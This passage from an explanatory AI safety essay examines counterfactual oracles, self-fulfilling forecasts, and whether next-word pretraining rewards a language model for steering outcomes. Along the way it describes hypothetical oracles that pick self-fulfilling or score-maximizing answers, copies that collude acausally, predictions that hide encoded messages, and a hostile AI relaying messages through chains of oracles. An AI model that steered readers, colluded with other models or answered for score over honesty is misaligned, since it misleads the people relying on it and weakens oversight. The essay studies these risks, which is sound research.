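Someone suggested to Armstrong that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the present one. He replied that this would base every answer on an extremely unlikely world. If one answer in ten is hidden, the chance of five in a row being hidden is one in 100,000, and the person asking would probably be very frustrated by then and behave accordingly. Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions.

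### Two firms, two oracles

Competing oracles can also make self-fulfilling predictions without anyone breaking the rule. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer stays hidden, but its prediction takes into account that people will read the other firm's answer. If that answer is not a fixed point, the first oracle will predict something else, which will change the second oracle's prediction in turn. The two predictions can therefore match only at a fixed point.

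If investors in the toy market follow the average of the forecasts they can see, the two oracles' responses to each other climb from 6 toward 10.5, like the forecasts of the nested machines in Maxwell's argument. The responses stop slightly short of 10.5 if both firms sometimes hide their answers at the same time. The table gives the resulting forecasts for the company that would earn 6.

| Arrangement | One answer in ten hidden | One in a hundred hidden |
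| --- | --- | --- |
| One oracle, no repeated questions | 6 | 6 |
| One repetition after an erasure | 7.62 | 7.78 |
| Repetition until people can read an answer | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Two firms with separate random draws | 9.52 | 10.39 |
| Two firms that share one random draw | 6 | 6 |

Erasing answers less often would otherwise be convenient, but it brings two independent firms closer to the self-fulfilling forecast. Still, neither oracle is rewarded for moving the outcome toward something easy to predict, because each is graded only when its own answer is hidden. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the oracles' first forecasts would determine whether they ended at 10 or 90 percent, as with simple retraining.

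Armstrong described a worse possibility. When one firm's answer is hidden, people can usually read the other firm's, so each oracle could help the other get a good grade. Without communicating, two similar oracles might each reason that the other will make the same choice, and include something in their answers that benefits the other. But an oracle that considers only the effects its answer causes would see no benefit in this, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* states that its analysis assumes agents of that kind. Armstrong thought that whether other kinds would cooperate depends on how they make decisions, how they are rewarded, and what precautions people take.

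If the firms shared a single random draw, both answers would be erased together. This would restore the forecast of 6 and prevent the oracles from helping each other. The competing firms and everyone else with an influential oracle would have to agree to this. Armstrong considered a similar rule, under which an oracle answers as if all oracle messages published before its outcome is known had been erased. The more oracles the rule covers, the stranger an erasure becomes, because people who rely on forecasts every day would suddenly have none.

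Hudson and Treutlein conclude that avoiding fixed points altogether requires predictions about a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. If oracles merely happened not to exist, people in that world would want one and build it. Nobody knows how to train for a world where oracles are impossible, since no random draw can produce it. Such a world might also be too different from ours for predictions about it to be very useful. We could learn from them what alignment research people would do without AI, for example, but not which policies would work for governing AI.

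Another objection from the *Contest* discussion applies when the answer is a long text. A participant suggested committing to write, after a week in which the oracle has stayed silent, the most useful message you can think of to your past self, and asking the oracle to predict it. The same participant then noted that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it might write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver that message to people in a world where the takeover hadn't happened. The risk in any one week may be tiny, but if each message could include another oracle's prediction of the following week, a chain of predictions could reach decades ahead.

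The participants found a fairly simple way to break the chain, which is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. Customers could buy "erasure insurance" against the interruption. This doesn't help if a hostile AI appears within a single N-day period, but that AI would also have to be willing to put effort into a world it will never be in.

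## Does next-word training on existing text reward steering?

A GPT-style model first learns from existing text, a stage called pretraining because developers usually train the model further before releasing it. Pretraining does not reward steering, because the model's predictions cannot change the text they are scored against. Some people have raised serious doubts about this argument, partly because language models plan ahead and sometimes write suspiciously predictable text.

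### The next-word loss

For a text of T words, w₁ to w_T, the loss, or total penalty, is

−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})],

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second word after reading the first. Each term is a logarithmic score with the sign reversed. If the logarithms are to base 2, a word that the model gave a 50 percent chance costs 1 bit, and one that it gave 25 percent costs 2 bits.

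Suppose the text is "The bank survived the panic". After "The bank", the model gives "failed" a probability of 75 percent and "survived" 25 percent, so its loss on that word is 2 bits. The training program then has the model predict the word after "The bank survived", even though the model gave "failed" a higher probability. If the model had given "survived" only 1 percent, its loss would have been 6.6 bits, but every later word in the text would have been the same. Researchers use the term "teacher forcing" for always supplying the real preceding words.

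In the crowdfunding example, the website's forecast changed the campaign's chance of success. In training on existing text, a prediction doesn't change the word being predicted or any later word, so the corresponding slope, f′, is zero. The two derivatives that separated honest from steering forecasts are therefore equal, and the logarithmic score is lowest for a model that reports how often each word actually comes next.

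*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares this loss with a model's entropy, which is its average loss on text it generates itself. A model that wrote "zero zero zero" forever would have an entropy of 0, because it would give each next word a probability of 1, but its loss on real text would be enormous. Pretraining minimizes the loss on real text, so a model can't lower that loss by generating text that is easy to predict.

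### Fixed data and live outcomes

Lukas Finnveden and John Maxwell arrived at this distinction in 2019 while discussing the Predict-O-Matic. Finnveden had argued that training would favor a machine that understood its own influence and found fixed points, since its predictions would come true. He then realized that he had assumed online training while Maxwell had assumed offline training. He granted that if the developers fix the situations and outcomes beforehand, the predictions "obviously can't affect" the data used to grade them. He thought that a machine trained this way and then frozen probably wouldn't look for self-fulfilling answers.

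Johannes Treutlein applied the point to GPT-3 in 2022. A counterfactual oracle ignores the effect of its answer on events. GPT-3's answers can't affect text that people have already written, so its training is compatible with a model that reasons like a counterfactual oracle. In training on human ratings, by contrast, a person rates the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating depends on how the answer affects the reader, so this training rewards whatever effect raises the rating. Treutlein was willing to count text that people had written with the model's help as existing text, as long as nobody trained the model directly on evaluations of its own predictions. But he saw other problems with such text.

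Treutlein deliberately chose the weak word "compatible." Pretraining, like any training on old records, doesn't determine how a model will treat questions whose answers affect events, so he made no guarantee about what happens when people use the model.

The pseudonymous writer janus made a similar argument in an essay the same year. In it, janus described GPT as a simulator, a system that continues a text the way the world behind the text might have. According to janus, accuracy scoring works by "judging actions directly, rather than their consequences", like ethical theories that judge acts by rules instead of results.

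The essay also contrasts pretraining with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. One such generator of anime characters always drew them in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw. It could do this because it chose which pictures to submit. A language model doesn't get this choice during pretraining. If the next document is a confusing article about hands, the model has to predict it.

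A model trained this way can still learn to imitate people who steer. Maxwell's stock analyst looks for a column that will still be true after investors have read it, and a model that predicts such columns accurately must reproduce the result of that search. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly argues that a consequence-blind model will predict that a power-seeking character seeks power, but for the character's benefit rather than the model's.

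### Pyrite or hematite?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that this kind of training was safe from steering because gradient descent only corrects past predictions. He reasoned that if the model developed a habit by chance of making later text easier to predict, further training would be just as likely to discard the habit as to keep it. A few weeks later, he began to doubt this argument.

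His doubt arose because predicting one word can require considering later ones. Whether "a" or "an" follows "I bought" depends on the noun. A capable predictor might consider several ways to continue a whole text and pick the most coherent. Byrnes imagined asking such a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and then feeding it journal articles about whatever material it named. If articles about pyrite tend to be weird and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear, the system might answer "hematite" partly because of the articles it would be fed next.

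A commenter called interstice replied that this would be inconsistent. If the system is certain that an article about pyrite will follow the word "pyrite", then the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles, given that word, must add up to 100 percent. Getting one of them is therefore unsurprising, even though each particular article may be very surprising. Byrnes agreed, and said that "The following is a random number: 2113164" is likewise in a sense an unsurprising piece of text, although nobody could have guessed the number.

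Byrnes's system chose what it read, whereas the language models of the time, as he noted, learned from documents that developers had already downloaded. A model could still make the same mistake on fixed text, but this would increase its training loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sentence continues with "pyrite" 60 percent of the time, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely strange articles. Otherwise it continues with "hematite", always followed by the same clear article. A model that predicts these probabilities correctly has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the name of the material and 5.98 bits on the article. If it lowers the probability of "pyrite" to 10 percent to avoid the strange articles, its loss on the name rises to 2.05 bits, while its loss on the article stays at 5.98 bits because the strange articles appear just as often as before.

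With the same numbers, a model whose probabilities are exactly right can seem to steer. The hematite text has a probability of 40 percent, while each of the 1,000 pyrite texts has a probability of only 0.06 percent. Software that searches for the single most probable text will return the one about hematite, although "pyrite" is the more likely word. Software that samples, drawing words at random according to the model's probabilities, will write "pyrite" 60 percent of the time. Because the most probable complete text will look manipulative, interstice advised sampling instead.

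In Byrnes's second example, the model influences its training by accident. Perhaps somebody watches the predictions during training, and the model comes to expect that if it "predicts" a plea for help from inside a computer chip, along with a request for zeros, the next inputs will all be zeros. The plea would be a bad prediction, but the zeros would be very easy to predict. The example exposes a gap in the argument from fixed text, which assumes that nobody changes the text in response to the model. interstice pointed out that gradient descent still wouldn't encourage the plea, because the plea lowers accuracy at the moment the model makes it.

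Byrnes agreed that training would not reward manipulation itself. He still worried that it might arise as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere and guessing the larger context of a passage. Real systems also reason imperfectly. Suppose a system assigns x a high probability and y a low one, then learns that x causes y. It should usually raise its probability for y, but it might instead lower its probability for x. People often make this mistake. Byrnes expected a capable system to get it right more often than chance, but saw no way to guarantee that it always would.

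Interstice seems right that training on existing text gives the model no incentive to steer, and Byrnes is right that this doesn't prove the model won't steer. But on fixed text, the mistake Byrnes describes raises the model's loss whenever it occurs. We should therefore expect training to remove it in common situations and leave it mostly in unusual ones, where the model has had little correction.

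### Why does generated text repeat itself?

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same sentence. This seems to happen mostly because of what the model failed to learn and how software picks words from its probabilities, although it looks like the behavior Byrnes feared because a model that repeats itself can predict its own text almost perfectly.

Software usually lets the user adjust this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples words according to the model's probabilities. At lower temperatures, it picks the most likely words more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

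Cao and colleagues found that text sampled from language models at a temperature of 1 was less predictable than human text. It should have been more predictable if pretraining had taught the models to prefer easy text. They had models with up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for as many as 1,024 tokens. The models' penalty on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own continuations kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already measured this rise in GPT-2.

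The likely cause is that errors accumulate. The model eventually picks an odd word, which becomes part of the text it reads and makes another odd word more likely. Scale helps very little with ordinary prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical, cutting the gap between entropy and loss to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The model may also have a preference for easy text, but if so, it is too weak to stop this drift.

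Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) both reduce entropy, but they also raise the loss on human text. Predictable writing from a finished chatbot is therefore poor evidence about what pretraining rewards.

Models loop mainly at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a high-school mathematics contest to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one with 32 billion parameters looped in 37 percent. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

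OpenThinker3, a small model trained to imitate text from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4 percent. If OpenThinker3 had learned the text perfectly, it would have looped no more than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

They show how this can happen with a puzzle in which a model must find its way through a small network of paths. In the training examples, the correct step forward follows 70 percent of the time and a return to the start follows 30 percent of the time. Suppose the model can't tell which of five steps forward is correct. Its best prediction is then 14 percent for each of them and 30 percent for going back. Those probabilities are accurate given what the model knows, but software that always takes the most likely option will go back every time. It will loop endlessly,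 even though nothing in the training favored loops.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes earlier findings that once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next more probable, and that models may fall back on repetition when they are uncertain. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanations, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on the trained network, including the parts that learn to continue earlier patterns. Neither requires the model to prefer text it can predict.

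### Planning ahead without caring about later accuracy

Researchers have found models that look ahead when predicting the next word. In the discussion with Byrnes, one commenter had earlier doubted that a plain next-word predictor would do this, because imagining the rest of a text adds no information about the next word. That's true, but looking ahead can be a good way to use the information the model already has.

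The best-known case is a rhyme by Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended with "a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that the model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or choose "rabbit" in advance and write toward it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

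Simpler cases need less foresight. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found activity that represented "accountant" and made the model write "an" instead of "a". Removing this activity made "an" less likely. When the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the activity by five made "an" much more likely.

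In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them both with and without instruction tuning. They shifted each model's internal state at the end of a question toward a different answer. In all 23, this changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before it reached the noun. Since the effect also appeared in models without instruction tuning, next-word training seems enough to produce some planning.

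A model can plan this way without favoring words that make later predictions easier. Suppose that in real text, the opening about financial records continues with "an accountant" 60 percent of the time and otherwise with "a" and one of ten equally common job titles. To give "an" the correct 60 percent, the model has to take into account which nouns might come next. A model that favored easier predictions would give "an" more than 60 percent, because the noun after "an" is certain, while predicting the noun after "a" carries a loss of 3.3 bits. Pretraining penalizes that excess, just as it penalizes a model for avoiding "pyrite". The planning experiments show that models take later words into account, but the experiments don't test for this excess.

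Researchers also disagree about how far ahead models plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found information about the coming rhyme in the internal state of several large models at the end of a couplet's first line. They then replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept using the last word of the first line. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's method predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a simple count of common words did.

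Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 models settled on a rhyme early but seldom wrote the rest of the line to suit it. Maar and colleagues did find that earlier words prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have led toward it. These results suggest that models plan a little, and that larger models plan more, but that planning over a whole line is still inconsistent.

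In one respect, pretraining does make a model sacrifice present accuracy for later accuracy. A GPT-style network can reuse its internal work on earlier words when it predicts later ones, through a mechanism called attention. Training therefore adjusts the work done at each word to help predict the whole text, not only the next word. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model starts retrieving facts about the tower, although the next word is almost certainly "is". If its capacity is limited, it may predict the next word slightly worse to prepare for a harder one later. A GPT-style model is therefore not strictly myopic.

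*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an informal test of how much this preparation matters. The researchers trained four ordinary models and four modified ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In the modified models, training could not adjust the computation at earlier words to help predict later ones. The smallest modified model did almost as well as the ordinary one, but the gap grew with model size. The researchers published no figures, so this is only weak evidence.

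A toy model from the discussion of that essay shows that preparing for later words still doesn't amount to steering. The model receives a number and must predict two others in turn. One component interprets the number for two predictors, and the second predictor also receives the true first answer. Training may make the shared component favor the harder prediction, but it doesn't reward the first predictor for distorting its answer. If 0 is always followed by 0, while 1 is followed by something complicated, the first predictor still won't predict 0 too often.

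A predictor trained this way won't pass hidden messages either. Suppose the task is to predict the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. The first predictor could answer 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, encoded in the decimals, so that the second would only have to add 55 and 34. But the second predictor is given the real 55 instead of that answer, so the first would be penalized for a slightly wrong prediction without helping the second.

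Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may even reduce the pressure to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", it is penalized for that one error, but the program then supplies "an", so the error doesn't carry into the rest of the sentence. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model would have to continue from its own "a", so choosing an early word that makes the later ones easier could improve its score. They expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan. Maar and colleagues did find that instruction-tuned models generally planned more than their untuned versions, although they didn't test which part of the later training was responsible.

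## How would such a model answer when its answer affects the outcome?

Pretraining doesn't reward steering, but a pretrained model might still steer when it can. Suppose an investment newsletter asks a language model how likely a company's share price is to fall over the next year, and prints the answer for readers who trust it. In pretraining, the model's predictions never changed the text it was predicting, so a model that would ignore its effect on the newsletter's readers and a model that would exploit it can have exactly the same training loss.

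*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the training data give a model no incentive to account for the effects of its predictions. They give it no incentive to ignore those effects either, because they contain no case in which a prediction should have affected the outcome and didn't. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways that steering could arise even if nobody trains for it. One is this case, in which a model learns only from historical data and people then use it where it predicts that its answers can influence the outcome. Another is that the model has learned to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score.

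Arun Jose made a stronger claim about fixed text in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post that builds on Treutlein's comparison with counterfactual oracles. Jose argued that a model that took the consequences of its predictions into account would perform poorly in training, so gradient descent would constantly push against this behavior. That is true of a model that adjusts its predictions as if they could change the training text. But a model that recognizes the text as already finished would make no such adjustment, so it would not be penalized. The unused reasoning takes up some capacity, which is a weaker reason to expect training to remove it. Some of that reasoning is also useful in training, for predicting what people like Maxwell's stock analyst will write.

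### Is there a correct answer?

In an online discussion of GPT-3, one person asked whether its training objective was to predict the next word, the next word of typical internet text from 2019, or the next word of a passage drawn at random from the training data. The last best describes what the software did, but it doesn't define how well GPT-3 performs on prompts outside the data, so under that objective GPT-3 could not fail on them.

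Another participant agreed and saw no problem. GPT-3 received no feedback on text it never saw, and there is only a fact about what feedback it would have received if the developers had included that text. A third participant considered this the wrong question and thought it more useful to ask what kind of model the developers hope to get and what reason they have to think their training will produce it. The person who had asked the question drew the more worrying conclusion that if several objectives describe the same training equally well, a model could end up pursuing any of them.

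These objectives can lead to different answers to the newsletter's question. A model that predicts typical text from 2019 should write what an analyst of that time would have written, even if it could make a more accurate forecast. A model that predicts what newspapers will report next year has to account for how the newsletter's readers will react to its answer, and several answers might come true. Asking what feedback the model would have received doesn't help much, because that depends on whether we imagine the newsletter printed the answer.

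Readers reasonably want a forecast that is still right after they have read it, but the training loss doesn't determine whether the model will follow that standard.

### One share price, several oracles

Hudson and Treutlein work through the main ways in which oracles with the same training loss could differ. These differences matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the share price has a 40 percent chance of falling if the newsletter prints no forecast. If the newsletter prints a probability above 50 percent, readers sell and the true chance becomes 80 percent. If it prints 50 percent or less, readers are reassured and the true chance becomes 30 percent. A printed forecast of either 30 or 80 percent would therefore match the true chance.

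A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen without its influence, so it answers 40 percent. Because people read that answer, the true chance becomes 30 percent. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle factual if it instead predicts what will actually happen, including the effects of its forecast.

Even a factual oracle can be consequence-blind. Like Maxwell's dualist machine, it might not connect the AI forecast that the newsletter will print with the answer it is computing. It would then have to predict what the newsletter will print. If it assigns a 60 percent chance to a gloomy forecast, it calculates 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent. The newsletter prints 60 percent, readers sell, and the price probably falls. If it had assigned a 20 percent chance to a gloomy forecast, it would have answered 40 percent, which would have reassured readers.

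A consequence-blind oracle therefore has no incentive to steer the outcome, but its answer still affects it. The oracle could also model the newsletter's AI so accurately that its prediction ends at a fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein find this worrying because nobody knows which fixed point it would reach, but they think such an oracle could be safer than one that selects a fixed point for a purpose.

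A counterfactual oracle may still consider how its answer will affect the real world. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, and who knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could answer a question about a world without its forecast while choosing the answer for its effect in this one. If training had left it with a preference for falling prices, it could say 51 percent instead of 40, and asking about a world without the forecast would not have prevented this.

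A consequence-aware oracle that predicts the real world could still choose its answer in different ways. If it minimizes expected squared error, it outputs 80 percent, where the expected error is 0.16, rather than 30 percent, where it is 0.21. If it outputs the probability it assigns to the event given its own answer, 30 and 80 percent are equally good, and something else has to determine which one it gives.

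Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect honest reporting. An honest oracle and a score-maximizing one both have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximizing one must also calculate which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, that extra calculation never changes the answer in training, so a model without it is simpler and performs just as well. The argument is decent, but it depends on training generally tending to find simple models, and it doesn't determine which honest answer the newsletter gets.

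*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* illustrates this last point with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and 10, 80 and 90 percent would each turn out to be correct if reported, although 80 percent would be unstable. The oracle's choice among these numbers would affect her company's chances, but her question gives it no basis for choosing.

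### Later questions and other oracles

All these oracles were myopic. Pretraining is equally consistent with several kinds of non-myopic oracle, because a model's predictions in training don't affect how many questions it gets or how hard they are. Suppose that if the share price falls, worried readers will send in ten more questions, each with an average penalty of 0.1. For an oracle that minimizes its total penalty, the expected total is 0.96 if it predicts an 80 percent chance of a fall and 0.51 if it predicts 30 percent, so it predicts 30 percent. An oracle that earns one point per question, minus the penalty, gains from the extra questions, so it predicts 80 percent.

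| Oracle | Answer | True chance of a fall once printed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts a world where nobody reads its answer | 40% | 30% |
| Predicts the real world, but expects a gloomy forecast from some other source with 60% probability | 60% | 80% |
| Knows its effect and reports honestly | 30% or 80% | 30% or 80% |
| Knows its effect and picks the best expected score | 80% | 80% |
| Minimizes its total penalty, including later questions | 30% | 30% |
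| Maximizes its total points, including later questions | 80% | 80% |

Oracles could also differ in whether they choose each answer for its expected accuracy at the time or try to make their earlier answers come true. This difference matters only if the oracle gets a second chance to influence the event. Suppose the newsletter prints the 80 percent forecast and asks a follow-up question about the same company a month later. The second kind of oracle would have a reason to keep readers selling. Old text offers no such second chance, so both kinds would have performed equally well in training.

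Finally, Hudson and Treutlein distinguish causal from acausal reasoning. A causal oracle considers only the effects of its own answer. An acausal oracle also considers what its answer reveals about systems that will probably reason the same way, such as copies of itself.

Suppose two newsletters consult copies of the same model, and readers sell only if both print a probability above 50 percent. A causal oracle that expects the other copy to say 30 percent can't start a sell-off alone, so it also says 30 percent. An acausal oracle reasons that if it says 80 percent, its copy will too. Both copies would then have an expected error of 0.16 instead of 0.21, so it says 80 percent. The same reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia, because an oracle might give a slightly worse answer now if that indicates that its past and future copies are helping each other.

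Hudson and Treutlein think it's at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, and they hope the same is true of oracles that reason causally. But a clever acausal oracle would behave exactly like a causal one on the training data. They think an ideal oracle would ignore both its causal and its acausal influence, but such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that even defining everything such an oracle would have to ignore is hard. An answer can affect its own accuracy through the people who read it or other AI systems that anticipate it, and it can also change which questions people ask next.

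The proposed "Scientist AI", a predictor meant to estimate probabilities without pursuing outcomes, has the same gap. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its training as "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers do not reward predictions for their effects after deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this requirement to the training rather than the predictor because a half-trained predictor's errors can accidentally favor one outcome over another, and an untrained predictor almost certainly fails the requirement. The requirement is sensible, but controlling what training rewards does not settle how the finished predictor will generalize.

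### Would people go along with a bad forecast?

People's reactions limit the harm a self-fulfilling answer can do. If an oracle predicts that a plan will end badly, people usually drop the plan, and the prediction doesn't come true. Hudson and Treutlein therefore expect self-fulfilling answers to look good to the people who hear them, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same prediction.

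They differ on how reassuring this is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that this gives a steering model an incentive to search for predictable futures that merely seem good, and that people are poor judges of complicated situations far in the future. Hudson and Treutlein are somewhat less worried, because a future only has to look good enough for people to cooperate. Once they do, making it look better may gain the oracle nothing, so it may not search very far for futures that look attractive.

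This protection fails for the share price, as it does in a bank run. Shareholders as a group would prefer that the price not fall, but each reader who expects it to fall does better by selling before the others. A bleak forecast can therefore come true even though nobody wants it to.

### Can self-fulfilling answers arise without an incentive?

A commenter on Jose's post thought that self-fulfilling answers were the wrong thing to worry about. Training rewards accuracy on the next word, not long-run accuracy about the world. If a language model did pursue its training objective, the commenter argued, it would choose highly probable continuations. These might have bad consequences, but they wouldn't look like self-fulfilling prophecies.

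Jose replied that the problem arises even if the model doesn't pursue low loss. A model that only continues text must still answer when a user asks whether a share price will rise or fall, and the true continuation depends on what it writes. Jose thought the model would most likely simulate a forecaster like itself, which simulates a cruder one, and so on, though it might solve for a fixed point directly.

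With the newsletter's numbers, such a stack of imagined forecasters quickly reaches a self-fulfilling answer. The crudest one ignores the effect of forecasts and says 40 percent. The next predicts what happens after a forecast of 40 percent and says 30 percent, as do all the others. If the crudest one had guessed 60 percent instead, the rest would have said 80 percent. As with the nested machines in Maxwell's argument, no incentive is involved.

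Jose is therefore right that a self-fulfilling answer doesn't need an incentive. An incentive to pick the best-scoring answer would make a model consistently favor whichever outcome is easier to predict. The stack instead favors whichever outcome is on the same side of 50 percent as its first guess, which could be the better or worse outcome.

Jose's post also considers a milder possibility, in which the model discards continuations that wouldn't come true and samples from the rest according to how plausible they are. If forecasts of 30 percent and 80 percent would both come true, and analysts would print 30 percent three times as often, so would the model. Jose expects this to be fairly safe, because the model's answers stay close to what people would ordinarily write. Solving directly for a fixed point doesn't keep answers close to ordinary writing, and Jose considers it more likely to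 produce dangerous predictions.

### Does the model know that it is answering?

An oracle could answer 40 percent in the newsletter example for two reasons. It might have an accurate model of its situation but have learned to predict a world without its forecast, or its model of the world might not include the forecast at all. Hudson and Treutlein consider the second case safer but much harder to arrange. A model unaware of its influence can't deliberately use it, but engineers would have to find and remove whatever in the network represents the model itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer its own existence, which it might do even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

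Today's chatbots have plenty of evidence that they are producing the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that developers usually train them with explicit statements that they are AI systems. Users can also supply missing details in the prompt, as when the newsletter's editor writes that two million subscribers will read the answer. A lack of such evidence may offer some protection with a purely pretrained model that continues an article, but it offers little once people consult a chatbot openly.

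Predicting that people will read an answer is different from predicting what the answer will be. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes tests of the second ability. In one, a model must predict the first, second or third word of the answer it would normally give to a question, without reasoning step by step. In another, the model is given an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and states its immediate probability of taking each. It must then predict the probabilities it would give after working through the dilemma in detail.

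A model that did well on such tests could make a good estimate of the forecast the newsletter will print. That would help an honest oracle find an answer that is still right once people have read it. But good results wouldn't show that the model uses this ability when it forecasts a share price, or that it recognizes the printed forecast as its own, a step Maxwell doubted a machine would take. Poor results wouldn't be very reassuring either, because a model that can predict how readers would react to each possible answer can pick the best-scoring one without predicting what it will say.

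Some self-knowledge may make a model safer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking only about times before the model existed, since it can't influence the past. This works only if the model knows that it isn't living in that past. Otherwise it might try to influence events that it thinks haven't happened yet. But the model's existence is also evidence about how history turned out, so when asked to imagine a different past, the model might keep predicting that somebody builds it. That would bring back the self-reference that the method was meant to avoid.

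### Has anyone tested this?

An appendix to *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a test of whether a model uses its answers to steer events. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that steers events might name a simple experiment, because the result is easier to predict. The researchers then ask again, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer, and compare the two answers.

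Nobody seems to have published results from this test, or from any other that varies a forecast's influence and checks whether a language model's answer changes accordingly. The closest evidence is a remark in Jose's post that preliminary tests seemed to show GPT-3 using its predictions of how people react to GPT-3's output. The post gives no figures, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the remark is little evidence about them.

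Researchers who study forecasting benchmarks have raised the related question of whether models answer to win or to be accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the answers to many benchmark questions depended on the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose, to simplify, that the election was a coin toss and determined the answer to every question. An honest forecaster would say 50 percent each time and have a squared error of 0.25. One that answered as if one candidate were certain to win would have an expected squared error of 0.5, but half the time it would get a perfect score and beat every honest forecaster.

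The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to answering strategically in this sense. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, it is unclear whether language models do the same, partly because their forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. Clear evidence that they did would show that a model gives the answer that scores best rather than its honest estimate, which is the assumption behind the 80 percent answer in the newsletter example. It would not show that the model steers outcomes, since a bet on an election doesn't change who wins.

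The test with the experiments would also be hard to interpret. When researchers promise to do whatever a model predicts, their question becomes something like a request for advice, and a helpful assistant might suggest a simple experiment because it is practical. A clearer test would give the model the newsletter's question along with the readers' reactions, and vary which self-fulfilling answer is more certain. If the self-fulfilling answers are 30 and 80 percent, a model that maximizes its score should answer 80. If they are 10 and 60 percent, it should answer 10, because the expected squared error is 0.09 at 10 percent and 0.24 at 60. A model that favors answers that protect shareholders would choose the lower number both times, and an honest model with no preference would have no reason to choose the more certain answer in both versions.

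## What changes when a model's own outputs feed back into its training?

A model that learns only from existing text gains nothing by steering what it predicts, because its predictions can't change that text. Developers now train language models in ways that can break this condition. One model's text can end up in its successor's training corpus, people rate models' answers, and software grades models' forecasts against what later happened. When a corpus includes model-written text, this argument still holds within each training run, but not across a series of runs. It fails for ratings, and it holds for graded forecasts as long as the forecasts can't affect the events.

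### Training on text that earlier models wrote

Suppose a website publishes an article that a language model wrote, and developers download it a year later to train the next model. The article is by then as fixed as anything a person wrote, so training on it doesn't reward steering. But over several generations, the training data comes to depend on what earlier models wrote, and successive models can drift into a self-fulfilling state, as the crowdfunding website did when it retrained on its own results.

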